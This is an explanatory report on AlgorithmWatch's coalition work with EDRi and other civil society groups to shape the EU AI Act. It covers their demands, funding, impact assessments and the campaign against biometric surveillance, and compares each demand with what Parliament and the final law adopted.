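# AlgorithmWatch's coalition work with EDRi and other civil society groups on EU AI regulation

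## Who belongs to the coalition, and who does what?

AlgorithmWatch is a non-profit organisation with offices in Berlin and Zurich. It investigates automated decision-making, the use of software to predict what people will do or to make decisions about them. Since 2021 it has campaigned on the European Union's AI Act with European Digital Rights (EDRi), Access Now, Amnesty International and a changing group of other organisations. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, it entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU amended it in 2026 through the AI Omnibus. The coalition is loosely organised, with a small group drafting common positions and many more organisations signing them, and each member keeps its own budget and priorities.

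### AlgorithmWatch and EDRi

Lorena Jaume-Palasí, Lorenz Matzat, Matthias Spielkamp and Katharina Anna Zweig founded AlgorithmWatch, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's entry *Algorithm Watch (AlgorithmWatch)*. The Berlin organisation is a charitable limited company dating from 2017. AlgorithmWatch's *financial statement as at 31.12.2025* (2026) lists three shareholders. Spielkamp, a journalist who still runs the organisation, holds half the shares, and Christina Elmer and Angela Müller hold a quarter each. Müller also directs the Swiss sister organisation, AlgorithmWatch CH. The Berlin company had an average of 27 employees in 2025.

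AlgorithmWatch does research, journalism and lobbying. Around three German state elections in 2024, its researchers put 817 prompts to language models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google and collected 598,717 answers. Many of the errors they had seen a year earlier persisted, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Annual Report 2024* (2026). That year it also gave stipends to eight journalists who report on algorithms. Its policy staff told the Bundestag's digital committee that Germany should ban remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance by face, gait or other bodily traits) in public spaces, without exceptions.

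EDRi is a network of organisations with a common office in Brussels. EDRi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 47 members, 12 affiliates and 9 observers, and an office of 19 full-time staff and one part-timer. Members vote at the general assembly and help to set EDRi's political line. Affiliate status is a step towards membership and normally lasts two years at most. Observers join the discussions but have no vote. AlgorithmWatch is not a member, affiliate or observer. It does not appear on EDRi's current list, *Our Network*, and AlgorithmWatch's *Transparency & Governance reporting* declares "no membership in any other organization". As an outside partner, it can choose whether to join an EDRi campaign but has no vote on what the network does.

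AlgorithmWatch and EDRi work together in the AI core group, a small set of organisations that drafts the coalition's positions on the Act. EDRi puts the group at 20 active members plus "some close allies", and AlgorithmWatch is one of the allies. Eleven people from nine organisations, including two people from AlgorithmWatch, put their names to the coalition's assessment of the final text, AlgorithmWatch's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024). They thanked Sarah Chander for leading the core group over the previous three years. Chander, formerly a senior policy analyst at EDRi, had since moved to Equinox, a racial justice organisation.

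### How the EU makes a law, and how the AI Act sorts systems

The European Commission has, with few exceptions, the sole right to propose EU laws. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, then amend the proposal separately. Negotiators from all three institutions settle the final wording in closed meetings called trilogues, and both Parliament and Council have to approve the result. Outsiders can act at several points. Before it makes a proposal, the Commission runs consultations and appoints expert groups. According to EDRi's *From 'trustworthy AI' to curtailing harmful uses*, the international digital rights organisation Access Now sat on the expert group for AI and argued there for regulation grounded in human rights, while the Commission was thinking about ethics. In Parliament, campaigners can offer draft amendments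 to the members in charge of a file. The Council is harder to influence because its positions form in 27 capitals, where a group based in Berlin or Warsaw can do more than an office in Brussels. After a law is adopted, outsiders can still try to shape the guidelines and technical standards that fill in its details. In 2025, the core group ran a webinar to help organisations apply for seats on the Act's Advisory Forum, and EDRi and its allies circulated a guide to answering the Commission's consultation on high-risk systems.

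The AI Act sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose. *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* (Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues, 2024) describes four levels. The Act bans unacceptable-risk systems, such as some forms of social scoring. High-risk systems, for example in hiring, education or policing, are legal but must meet security, transparency and quality requirements and undergo a conformity assessment. Limited-risk systems have only transparency duties (a chatbot must make clear that it is a machine), and minimal-risk systems have none. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules.

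An organisation's duties depend on whether it is a provider, which develops a system or places it on the market, or a deployer, which uses it. Iwańska and colleagues give the example of a program that assesses risk among welfare recipients. If a company sells it to several cities, the company is the provider and each city is a deployer. If Amsterdam orders such a program for itself alone and runs it under its own name, or has its own staff write it, the city must fulfil both sets of duties. Several of the coalition's demands concerned deployers because the city, not the software firm, makes the decision about the person on welfare.

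### How a joint statement comes about

The coalition works mainly through joint statements, which a few organisations draft and many sign. The November 2021 statement, issued seven months after the Commission's proposal, became the model for later ones. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* lists ten drafters: EDRi, Access Now, the Panoptykon Foundation (Poland), epicenter.works (Austria), Bits of Freedom (the Netherlands), AlgorithmWatch, the European Disability Forum, Fair Trials, PICUM and ANEC. The first five are EDRi and four of its current members. The other five are not on EDRi's list. Fair Trials works on criminal justice, PICUM (the Platform for International Cooperation on Undocumented Migrants) works on migrants' rights, and ANEC represents consumers in the bodies that write technical standards.

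The statement does not attribute its nine demands to particular drafters, but the demands closely match the drafters' areas of work. One demand concerns accessibility, another technical standards, another environmental impact, and the proposed bans cover crime prediction and the profiling of migrants. An organisation that helps draft a statement can get its own subject into a text that a hundred others then support.

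By the launch, 115 organisations had signed. They include digital rights groups such as the Chaos Computer Club, but also the App Drivers and Couriers Union, the Movement of Asylum Seekers in Ireland, the Belgian Disability Forum, a Spanish Roma foundation and Dutch campaigners against the arms trade. Oddly, ANEC was one of the drafters but is not among the signatories.

Signing a statement takes little effort, so the 115 signatories were not necessarily all working on the legislation. Nor did they necessarily agree on anything beyond the text. AlgorithmWatch and the Future of Life Institute, which is best known for its warnings that advanced AI could endanger humanity, agreed on the wording of an EU law in 2021 and both signed that year's statement. But in a September 2025 position paper, AlgorithmWatch asked policymakers to concentrate on accountability rather than on artificial general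 intelligence and "Longtermist Abstractions". (Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now.) Iwańska and colleagues, who work at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, an EDRi member, likewise warn that longtermist groups draw attention away from harms that AI already does, though they don't name any organisation.

Campaigners can also reuse a finished statement in their own countries. In September 2023, during the trilogues, Beeko and Spielkamp (2023) wrote an open letter in German on behalf of Amnesty and AlgorithmWatch. They wanted negotiators to keep the fundamental rights impact assessment, in which a deployer describes in writing, before using a high-risk system, how it may affect people's rights. They attached the coalition's English statement and pointed out that 150 German and European organisations shared its positions.

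### Who contributes what

The fullest account of the division of labour is the *Impact report* (2023) of the European AI & Society Fund, through which a group of foundations finances work on AI. The report summarises what 16 grantees wrote about their own work. Grantees have every reason to describe success to their funder, but the report is specific about who did which job.

Access Now and EDRi coordinated the coalition. They put much of their new capacity into developing a common position that groups with very different concerns could accept, and they kept their websites up to date to help others follow the negotiations. PICUM, which knew how authorities use technology on migrants, worked with EDRi, Access Now and the Refugee Law Lab to coordinate #ProtectNotSurveil, a campaign on AI in migration that mobilised 200 organisations and academics. ANEC took part in European standard-setting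 on AI and trained other groups to do the same. The standards have large effects because they turn the Act's general requirements into concrete ones that providers have to meet.

The European Disability Forum pressed for accessibility and could draw on national disability organisations across Europe. It describes its advocacy towards the EU institutions as joint work with EDRi and the AI core group. Amnesty, an observer at EDRi, brought its own researchers and a far larger public following than any digital rights group has. It contributed to the joint 2024 verdict and also published its own.

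AlgorithmWatch began by contributing research. Its work on AI at Europe's borders reached millions of television viewers in 2024, when the German satirical programme *ZDF Magazin Royale* featured it. It ran a campaign across Germany on biometric recognition in the AI Act, and it belongs to the German arm of Reclaim Your Face, the European campaign against biometric surveillance in public spaces. It also pressed for rules on AI's ecological footprint, which the Fund notes many other groups did not prioritise.

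While the EU institutions worked on the Act, the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 member states, was negotiating a binding treaty on AI. AlgorithmWatch co-coordinated civil society organisations' contributions to those talks, which, the Fund remarks, "often fly under the radar". The Fund does not say who shared the task or what came of it. The groups plainly lost on national security. In their 2024 verdict on the AI Act, they complain that the new convention, like the Act, contains a broad exemption for it.

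The clearest example of how the coalition's members work together is their work on emotion recognition, software that claims to read feelings from faces, voices or other bodily signals. Technology companies had argued that it was useful for autistic people, which made campaigners for a ban look as if they would take an aid away from disabled people. Access Now, together with EDRi, asked the European Disability Forum and the European Council of Autistic People about this claim. Both doubted that autistic people needed the technology and that it could work at all, as did scholars. The coalition then included the autistic council's input in its position on the AI Act. Access Now later interviewed the council and other disability advocates for a report on biometric profiling.

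The Fund presents this story as a success but does not name the companies or their products, so readers cannot check how strong the industry's case was. Still, the procedure is sound, because when the companies made a claim about what a group of people wanted, the campaigners consulted that group's own organisations before answering. In 2024 the Fund gave the European Council of Autistic People €30,000 for its own project on autistic people and AI.

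### Who pays

Foundations pay for most of this work. The European AI & Society Fund, then called the European AI Fund, made its first open call with a budget of €1 million, raised it to €1.55 million and chose 16 organisations, including AlgorithmWatch, Access Now and ANEC. In 2025 the Fund had 17 funding partners and supported 60 organisations in 27 countries, according to its *Annual report 2025*. The Fund's *Announcing €2m further grantmaking to support work on AI & Society* (2024) lists grants to the core organisations that ran until December 2025, and its *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI* lists their two-year grants that began in January 2026.

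| Organisation | Grant to December 2025 | Grant from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AlgorithmWatch | €165,607 | not on the list |
| EDRi | €160,000 | €120,000 |
| European Disability Forum | €124,500 | €160,000 |
| ANEC | €105,120 | €118,800 |

EDRi's new grant pays for advocacy through its AI coordination group, among other things. For 2026, the Fund assessed proposals from 24 grantees. It renewed its support for 14 and ended it for the other ten, which it does not name.

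Neither AlgorithmWatch nor EDRi depends mainly on the Fund for its income. AlgorithmWatch took in about €2.01 million in 2025, of which €1.93 million came from grants and €35,379 from donations. Four funders each supplied more than a tenth of its budget: the Alfred Landecker Foundation, Stiftung Mercator, the Schöpflin Stiftung and the German federal ministry for education and family affairs. EDRi took in €2.47 million. Foundations gave 72% of that, including €128,434 from the Fund, about 5% of the total. Companies gave another 17%, including the largest single contribution of the year, €250,000 from Vodafone Germany.

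In 2023, grantees told the European AI & Society Fund that they had too little money and that it came for short periods. The first grants covered 12 to 18 months of work on a law that took three years to pass, and one organisation that received half of what it had asked for had to cut its plans drastically. Competition for grants has grown since. The Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026) reports that it received a record 325 proposals in 2025 and had €2.4 million in new money to distribute.

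Coalitions also take time that their members haven't budgeted for. Most grantees thought working together was effective, but they said a coalition across movements, in which each side gives something to the other, needs time, resources and commitment. Panoptykon's experts spent more hours on legislation than planned, and a few groups found that unplanned work to counter industry lobbying got in the way of their other plans. EDRi wanted more time to plan with other organisations.

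Grantees described the Council's decision-making as opaque and closed to civil society organisations. No EU law passes without the Council's consent, so a coalition that is strong in Parliament can win an amendment there and then lose it in the trilogue.

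## What did the groups ask of the AI Act, and what did they get?

The coalition asked the EU to hold organisations accountable for the consequences of the AI they use, give rights to the people affected, and ban some uses outright. The European Parliament accepted most of these demands in June 2023. The final Act of 2024 keeps several of the new duties but exempts police, migration and security authorities from many of them.

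### The nine demands of November 2021

The joint statement that AlgorithmWatch and its partners launched in November 2021 makes nine demands:

1. A way to update the Act's risk categories as AI and its uses change.
2. Bans on systems that pose an unacceptable risk to fundamental rights, including social scoring, crime prediction, the profiling of migrants and several kinds of biometric surveillance.
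3. Duties for deployers of high-risk systems, including a published fundamental rights impact assessment.
4. Registration of high-risk uses in the EU's public database, by deployers as well as providers.
5. Rights for affected people, such as an explanation of a decision and access to a court.
6. Accessibility requirements for all AI systems.
7. Public information on the resources that AI systems consume and the greenhouse gases they cause.
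8. Technical standards that settle only technical questions, with civil society taking part.
9. Enough money for enforcement, and no exemption for AI in the EU's large databases.

Several of these demands follow from an objection to the Act's fixed risk levels. The signatories argued that risk also depends on where and how people use a system, so nobody can fully determine it beforehand. EDRi's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* (2022), which AlgorithmWatch helped to draft, gives the example of a facial authentication system that could meet all the Act's technical requirements and still put people under disproportionate surveillance once a particular shopping centre installs it. The provider examines the software before selling it and without knowing about the shopping centre.

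The groups concluded that lawmakers must be able to change the lists of risky uses, and that deployers need duties of their own. The Commission's proposal required deployers to do little beyond following the provider's instructions, feeding in relevant data and monitoring the system. EDRi and its partners also worried that a law aimed almost entirely at providers would let large technology firms set the terms on which public services run.

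The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) went further, wanting providers and deployers to assess the impact of their systems repeatedly and even providers outside the high-risk list to carry out a basic check. The legal scholars Rangone and Megale share the underlying concern. In *Risks Without Rights?*, they warn that fixing risk levels in advance can make the law obsolete, and they think the spread of large language models has already shown this.

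The objection is sound, but judging risk by context makes the law less predictable. A company wants to know before it builds something whether the law will apply, and "it depends on the context" doesn't tell it. The coalition itself came to value predictability. In 2023 it defended the Commission's original list as clear and objective, because negotiators were considering a rule that would let providers judge their own systems harmless. The two positions are consistent if context can add duties but never remove them. The groups probably meant this, though they didn't say so explicitly in their statements.

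### What the later statements added

The 2021 statement mentioned migration only briefly. AlgorithmWatch and its partners were more specific in their response to Parliament's 2022 draft report, where they asked for bans on AI that profiles individual migrants or scores the risk they pose, AI lie detectors, and forecasting tools that authorities use to stop people from migrating.

In December 2022, the four organisations that coordinate #ProtectNotSurveil led a separate statement on migration. According to Access Now (2022), 163 organisations and 29 individuals supported it. AlgorithmWatch explains in *Joint statement* that it signed because migration authorities hold great power over the people they assess and reveal little about the systems they use, while those people have few practical ways to defend themselves.

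The July 2023 statement, supported by 150 organisations, came at the start of the trilogues. Parliament and the Council had both taken positions by then, so the groups could object to particular clauses. The full text, Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, calls on negotiators to reject the Council's blanket exemption for national security and its exceptions for police and migration authorities. For the first time in a joint statement, the groups also asked for EU providers to follow the same rules when their systems affect people abroad, for public interest organisations to be able to lodge complaints, and for providers of general-purpose AI to have clear duties. They extended their proposed ban on predictive policing to systems that target places.

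### What Parliament accepted and what became law

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). The table below compares nine demands from the statements with that position (available in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) and the final law. The last column mostly follows the joint assessment that AlgorithmWatch and its partners made in April 2024 from the text of 6 March. "Gatekeepers" are the very large platform companies that the EU designates under its Digital Markets Act.

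| Demand | Parliament, June 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Published impact assessments by deployers of high-risk systems | Yes, with six weeks' consultation; public authorities and gatekeepers publish a summary | Yes, without compulsory consultation; police and migration authorities publish nothing |
| Registration by deployers of high-risk systems | Compulsory for public authorities and gatekeepers, voluntary for others | Compulsory for public authorities; police and migration entries are not public |
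| Complaints and explanations | Right to complain, to an explanation and to challenge the authority in court | Right to complain and to an explanation; no express right to representation |
| Accessibility of all AI systems | Equal access as a general principle; accessible notices about AI use | Compulsory for high-risk systems only |
| Ban on all predictive policing | Ban on predicting offences from profiling, personality, location or past behaviour | Partial ban |
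| Bans on risk profiling and on forecasting to prevent migration | No such bans; border surveillance and forecasting become high-risk | No such bans; forecasting is not on the high-risk list |
| No blanket exemption for national security | No such exemption | Exemption for systems used solely for national security |
| Same rules for systems that affect people abroad | EU providers may not sell banned systems abroad | No such limit |
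| Public reporting of energy and resource use | Providers of high-risk systems document energy use | Providers of large general-purpose models document energy use |

The groups did best where they asked for transparency and procedural requirements in ordinary public administration. A welfare office, unlike a private employer, now has to register its high-risk systems and enter a summary of its impact assessment in a public database. Police and migration authorities enter less information, in a section that the public cannot see, so journalists cannot use the database to find out whether a police force uses a given system.

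The coalition asked for a whole section on the rights of affected people and got a short chapter on remedies. People can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and can ask a deployer to explain certain decisions. AlgorithmWatch and its partners doubt that these authorities can enforce compliance. They also regret that the Act gives people no right to have an organisation represent them, which matters to anyone who cannot easily deal with an authority alone.

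Parliament's ban on predictive policing covered groups as well as individuals, and administrative offences as well as crimes. The final Article 5 bans predicting that a person will commit a crime, but only if the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. A police force that also uses other evidence about the person can therefore fall outside the ban.

On migration, the coalition had already lost its main demand in Parliament. Access Now's *Historic vote in the European Parliament* (2023) welcomed a "much-improved" text but criticised it because its protections stopped at the border. Parliament did add two uses to the high-risk list: border surveillance that identifies people and the forecasting of migration movements. The final law left forecasting off the list. AI in the EU's large migration databases, including Eurodac and the Schengen Information System, does not have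 to comply until 2030.

The national security exemption applies to private companies as well as governments. Governments rely on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security solely to each member state. The coalition argues that the EU's Court of Justice does not accept national security as an automatic exemption from EU law, and that a government should have to justify each exception. Otherwise, it warns, a government could introduce mass surveillance without an impact assessment or any other safeguard in the Act. EDRi's *One year of the AI Act* (2025) acknowledges that the Commission's later guidelines on prohibited AI narrow what counts as a national security use. But the guidelines do not change the law, and EDRi still wants the exemption removed.

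The final Act is also weaker than Parliament's version on exports. It lets EU companies sell systems abroad that are banned in the EU. Parliament's version would have prohibited this, though it did not meet the groups' request to extend the high-risk rules to exports.

### The impact assessment from draft to law

The Commission's proposal contained no fundamental rights impact assessment, so the coalition drafted an article requiring one. The surviving draft, EDRi's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, is undated, but the 2022 paper of the same title summarises the same contents. Before using a high-risk system, a deployer would have to describe the system's purpose, say where and for how long it would run, and check that the use was lawful. It would also have to set out the likely effects on fundamental rights, marginalised people and the environment, then notify outside bodies and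 give them six weeks to respond. The deployer could not use the system unless it found adequate ways to reduce the risks, and if it went ahead, it would have to publish the results of the assessment.

On 30 June 2022, two parliamentary committees debated some 3,000 amendments to the Commission's proposal. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments to protect fundamental rights* reports that the Socialists and Democrats and several other political groups wanted an impact assessment before any use of a high-risk system. Brando Benifei, a Socialist and one of the two members in charge of the file, called this a crucial point missing from the proposal.

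Parliament's Article 29a follows the coalition's draft from a year earlier closely. Both require "a clear outline of the intended geographic and temporal scope" of the use. Both list equality bodies, consumer protection agencies, social partners and data protection agencies, in that order, and give them six weeks to respond. Both bar the deployer from using the system if it cannot show how it will reduce the risks.

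Parliament also softened the draft. Small and medium-sized companies did not have to consult anyone, and systems in critical infrastructure were exempt. Deployers needed an assessment only for the first use of a system, while the coalition had wanted one for each new deployment. Most private companies did not have to publish anything. In one respect Parliament asked for more than the coalition, by requiring deployers to describe how they would arrange human oversight and handle complaints.

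In the trilogue, negotiators kept the assessment but weakened it considerably. Deployers must list the risks of harm to people, but AlgorithmWatch and its partners point out that the Act does not explicitly require deployers to judge whether those risks are acceptable under fundamental rights law, or to prevent them. Deployers need only say what they will do if the harm occurs. Negotiators dropped compulsory consultation in the last stages. Article 27 of the final Act also limits the duty to carry out an assessment to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance.

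Under Parliament's text, a city using a program to score welfare recipients' risk of committing fraud, for example, would have had to ask equality bodies for their views and try to involve representatives of the recipients. It could not have started without a plan to reduce the harm. Under the Act, the city can start once it has written down the risks and its planned response, notified the market surveillance authority and published a summary. A police force with a high-risk system publishes nothing, and for "exceptional reasons of public security" it may not even have to notify the authority.

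It is too early to say how much even this weaker duty will achieve. The AI Omnibus of 2026 delayed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems, which ECNL's *AI Omnibus* describes as the omnibus's most consequential change.

### Energy and resources

AlgorithmWatch also campaigned for rules on AI's use of energy and resources. The 2021 statement included them, but none of the specific demands of July 2023 concerns the environment. The case for reporting is that companies keep the environmental costs of their AI secret, so neither researchers nor lawmakers can work out how large the damage is or design rules to limit it.

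Parliament wanted providers of high-risk systems to record how much energy had been used in development and how much they expected the system to use in operation. It also told the Commission to develop a common reporting method. In the final law, the clearest duty is on providers of large general-purpose models, who must document the models' energy consumption, and the Commission has to work out how to measure it. The Act also calls for standards to reduce the energy and other resources that high-risk systems consume over their life cycle.

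The AI Act's rules on energy data fall short of what the groups asked for in 2021. They wanted public figures, but Article 53 lets regulators see the data on request and does not require anyone to publish them. AlgorithmWatch and its partners call the reporting standards a first step and note that they leave out much of the environmental damage, such as the use of water and minerals.

Even so, it is a real gain. The joint assessment claims that the first draft of the Act completely neglected environmental risks. That is slightly unfair, because the Commission had suggested voluntary codes of conduct on sustainability, though it had not proposed any duty. The European AI & Society Fund credits AlgorithmWatch with getting the subject into the Act. This is more plausible than most such claims, because few of AlgorithmWatch's partners made the subject a priority, although researchers had been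 calling for the same transparency.

### How the partners judged the result

In its headline, Access Now called the final Act "a failure for human rights, a victory for industry and law enforcement". AlgorithmWatch wrote in its own headline that member states "will have to plug surveillance loopholes". The European Disability Forum wrote of a "partial win on accessibility", Bits of Freedom said it was sceptical, and #ProtectNotSurveil called the Act a dangerous precedent.

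These organisations largely agreed about the contents of the law, and Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, the Disability Forum and Bits of Freedom all contributed to the critical joint assessment. They differed more in what each had wanted and what it could do next. The Disability Forum got a good part of its main demand, while migrants' organisations got very little of theirs. AlgorithmWatch works in Berlin, and the Act lets member states restrict some uses further, so it made sense to refer the problem to national governments.

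The verdicts also depend on what the Act is compared with. In June 2023, ECNL's *Big win for fundamental rights, as the European Parliament adopts the AI Act* (2023) celebrated Parliament's position, and the disappointment of 2024 was partly about losing some of those gains. Compared with the Commission's proposal, the final Act is stronger on impact assessments, registration, complaints, accessibility and energy, but weaker on national security. "Failure" is a fair word for what the Act does about migration, but too harsh for the law as a whole. By 2025 EDRi was saying, more mildly, that civil society had been "generally lukewarm" about the final law.

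### How much of this did the coalition cause?

EDRi told its funder, the European AI & Society Fund, that "without this coalition there wouldn't be any of the achievements". The Fund supports this claim with a long list of demands that Parliament adopted. But the grantees wrote their accounts in April 2023, before Parliament had voted, and the Fund then matched their demands to the outcome. These matches don't prove that the groups caused Parliament to adopt the demands.

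Members of Parliament or their staff very probably worked from the coalition's draft. The best evidence is the wording of the impact assessment, because the six-week consultation and the list of bodies to consult have no obvious earlier source that both texts could have copied. The wording on complaints is weaker evidence. The coalition's draft and Parliament's text describe in almost the same words where a person may lodge a complaint (the country where they live, where they work or where the infringement took place), but that phrase comes from Article 77 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, and both could have copied it from there.

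Parliament might have included an assessment even without the coalition. Several political groups backed the idea in 2022. It also had a powerful supporter outside the coalition in Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digitalisation minister. In a speech in Brussels that March, she recommended the impact assessment that the Netherlands already had for public authorities. EDRi and its partners quoted the speech to show that governments could accept the idea.

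Research on other lobbies supports the same conclusion. In *AI Regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) analysed 505 submissions to the Commission's 2020 consultation from companies, NGOs, research institutes and others. All types of organisation supported some mandatory rules, though businesses wanted laxer ones, especially in countries with strong AI industries. The study didn't measure what the organisations achieved, but it suggests that the EU would have regulated AI in some form without this coalition, which more likely influenced particular duties.

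Independent accounts of the legislative process give more weight to the institutions. Pop, in *Protecting fundamental rights in the age of AI*, notes that more than 120 groups had raised concerns and that Parliament's amendments arguably improved the safeguards, but this order of events doesn't show that the groups caused the improvement. Palmiotto (2025), in *The AI Act Roller Coaster*, traces the drafting process to identify what strengthened or weakened the protection of fundamental rights. Palmiotto stresses that views within the EU institutions differed broadly on the challenge AI poses to those rights and how to meet it. Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, calls the outcome a "realpolitik compromise" between rights and innovation.

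The final law falls furthest short of the coalition's demands on national security, policing and migration. The Council may help explain these losses, since it had introduced the national security exemption and the exceptions for police and migration authorities. On migration it is only part of the explanation, because the groups had not persuaded Parliament either.

The gains are harder to explain. In their 2024 assessment, AlgorithmWatch and its partners write that they "successfully convinced EU institutions" of the need for impact assessments. This is credible for Parliament, but there is little evidence about the Council. In the last trilogue, negotiators dealt with 21 open issues in 36 hours, and Social Europe's *The AI Act* noted soon afterwards that it was still unclear what they had traded. Governments may have accepted the impact assessment because the arguments convinced them,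 or because Parliament made concessions on policing in return.

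## What did the campaign against biometric surveillance achieve?

Campaigners wanted the EU to ban remote biometric identification in public spaces, without exceptions. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban all live use, and the campaign probably contributed to that result. The final AI Act bans live identification only for police, with exceptions that national governments can choose to use. In September 2026 the German parliament passed a law that allows the Federal Police to use live face recognition.

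### The argument for a ban

The fullest version of the argument is the global call of June 2021. Access Now, Amnesty, EDRi, Human Rights Watch and two organisations from India and Brazil drafted it, and AlgorithmWatch and its Swiss sister organisation signed. As AlgorithmWatch's *Open letter calling for a global ban on biometric recognition technologies* sets it out, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

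1. Cameras that can identify anyone at a distance end anonymity in public.
2. People who suspect that a camera can identify them become less willing to protest, meet or speak freely, even when all of this is lawful.
3. The harm falls unevenly. The systems make more mistakes with darker-skinned people, and police tend to try out new surveillance on poor and minority communities.
4. Neither better technology nor legal safeguards can remove the danger.
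5. Governments should therefore ban the technology in public spaces, for companies as well as for the state.

The call is mainly about identification, which compares one face with many to find out who someone is. Unlocking a phone only checks a face against the owner's, and the European campaigners said their ban would not affect this.

The third premise could not support a permanent ban by itself, since engineers may correct the errors. The signatories accept this but reply that a more accurate system makes surveillance more effective. Their case for a permanent ban therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise. They defend it by arguing that authorities find new uses for equipment once they have it, and that no oversight can rule out abuse. They reject a temporary ban because they expect that further study would only confirm their view.

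Governments and police forces answer that a few emergencies justify live identification. The Commission's 2021 draft listed three: searching for specific victims of crime, including missing children; preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life; and finding suspects in serious crimes. In these cases speed matters, officers cannot watch every camera in a city, and a judge can limit the search to a particular person, place and time. Germany's justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, made a similar case for a related power, searching the internet for faces. According to heise online's *Digital dragnet search*, Hubig said that withholding such tools from the authorities would be negligent and that people would still make the decisions.

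The campaigners reply that such exceptions limit only whom the police look for. To find one child in a railway station, the system still has to examine the face of everyone who walks through. A judge's order doesn't change that, and the cameras remain after the police have found the child. The signatories add that police already have enough other means to keep people safe, but they give no evidence for this.

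### The petition that fell short

Twelve organisations from EDRi's network launched the Reclaim Your Face campaign on 12 November 2020. More than 10,000 people signed its first call within two weeks, according to EDRi's *10,000 people demand a ban on biometric mass surveillance* (2020). On 17 February 2021 the campaign began collecting signatures for a European Citizens' Initiative, an official EU petition. The petition needed one million signatures, with a minimum number from each of seven countries. The Commission extended the deadline from February to 1 August 2022 because of the pandemic.

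The campaign collected "almost 80 thousand" signatures, by its own account in Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022). The news agency Pressenza (2024) gives the total as 78,092, less than 8% of the target. More than half came in the first six weeks. Statewatch's *Seeking your support for a specific ban on biometric mass surveillance practices*, an open letter of 1 April 2021, reported over 43,500 by then. Because the petition failed, EDRi sent no signatures to the Commission and deleted the data.

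The initiative was harder to sign than an ordinary online petition. Germans had to enter their full address and date of birth, and Italians the number of an identity document, details that people worried about surveillance are likely to be reluctant to give. The campaign also refused to use targeted advertising on social media, although by its count all six initiatives that had reached a million signatures had used it. Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?* lists €46,786 in declared funding, nearly all of it from EDRi.

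Falling short of the required number of signatures had limited consequences, because even a successful initiative only obliges the Commission to meet the organisers and respond, not to propose a law. The Commission also published its draft AI Act two months after the signature collection began, so the campaigners could then ask members of Parliament to amend an actual bill. They cited the number of signatures as evidence of public support in their letters to the Commission in 2021 and to Parliament in 2022.

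By the end, the petition had also brought together 76 organisations from 20 EU countries, including football supporters, a trade union federation and LGBTQ+ campaigners. The campaign had trained more than 80 volunteers to collect signatures on paper. An unnamed insider at the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, reportedly called the petition the most politically powerful initiative ever. The European Citizens' Initiative Forum's *Other Stories* repeats this claim and credits the petition with influencing Parliament, but is not independent confirmation because it relies partly on the campaign's own web pages.

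Some of the campaign's best-supported successes came from legal complaints rather than signatures. In May 2021 its Greek member Homo Digitalis complained about Clearview AI, a company that collects photographs of faces from the internet and lets its customers search them. The Greek data protection authority fined Clearview €20 million in July 2022. The Italian authority had fined it the same amount in March of that year, also after complaints from organisations in the campaign. The authorities were responding to specific complaints, so the link to the campaign is much clearer than it is for a vote in Parliament.

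### What AlgorithmWatch did

AlgorithmWatch was a partner in Reclaim Your Face, not an organiser. The Chaos Computer Club, Digitale Gesellschaft and Digitalcourage led the German campaign, which collected almost 30,000 signatures, more than a third of the total.

AlgorithmWatch contributed research to the campaign. A major finding of its *Automating Society Report 2020* was that face recognition was spreading fast in Europe. AlgorithmWatch's *Reclaim Your Face* reports that the technology had reached schools, stadiums, airports and casinos, and calls its spread arguably the "most concerning development in Europe". German police had tried face recognition on travellers at Berlin's Südkreuz station and used it on protesters against the G20 summit in Hamburg.

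AlgorithmWatch also signed the main open letters. In the letter of 1 April 2021, three weeks before the Commission published its draft, campaigners explained why they thought data protection law was not enough. That law already restricts the processing of biometric data, but companies were relying on people's supposed consent, and police were relying on an exception for processing that is "strictly necessary". After campaigners got a system in the Italian city of Como shut down, the same use appeared in Turin.

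On 10 May 2022, 53 organisations asked members of Parliament to extend the proposed ban to private companies and retrospective identification, and to delete all the exceptions. In their letter, which ARTICLE 19 (2022) published, they argued that the draft's many exceptions would in practice give a legal basis to surveillance that existing law forbade.

Germany's governing parties had promised in their 2021 coalition agreement to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces. In the September 2023 open letter that also defended the impact assessment, AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty asked the German justice and economics ministers to keep that promise for both live and retrospective identification. Germany nevertheless approved the final Act with its exceptions.

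### From the draft to Article 5

Live ("real-time") identification compares faces with a watchlist as people pass the camera. Retrospective ("post") identification searches recordings afterwards, so police can find out weeks later who attended a demonstration. The campaigners wanted to ban both, but the law treats them very differently.

| Practice | Commission's draft, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
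|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public spaces | Banned for police, with three groups of exceptions | Banned for everyone, without exceptions | Banned for police, with three groups of exceptions |
| Retrospective identification | Allowed as high-risk | Banned, except for police investigating a specific serious crime with a judge's approval | Allowed as high-risk, with extra rules for police |
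| Emotion recognition | Mostly a duty to inform people; high-risk for police and migration authorities | Banned in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Banned in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
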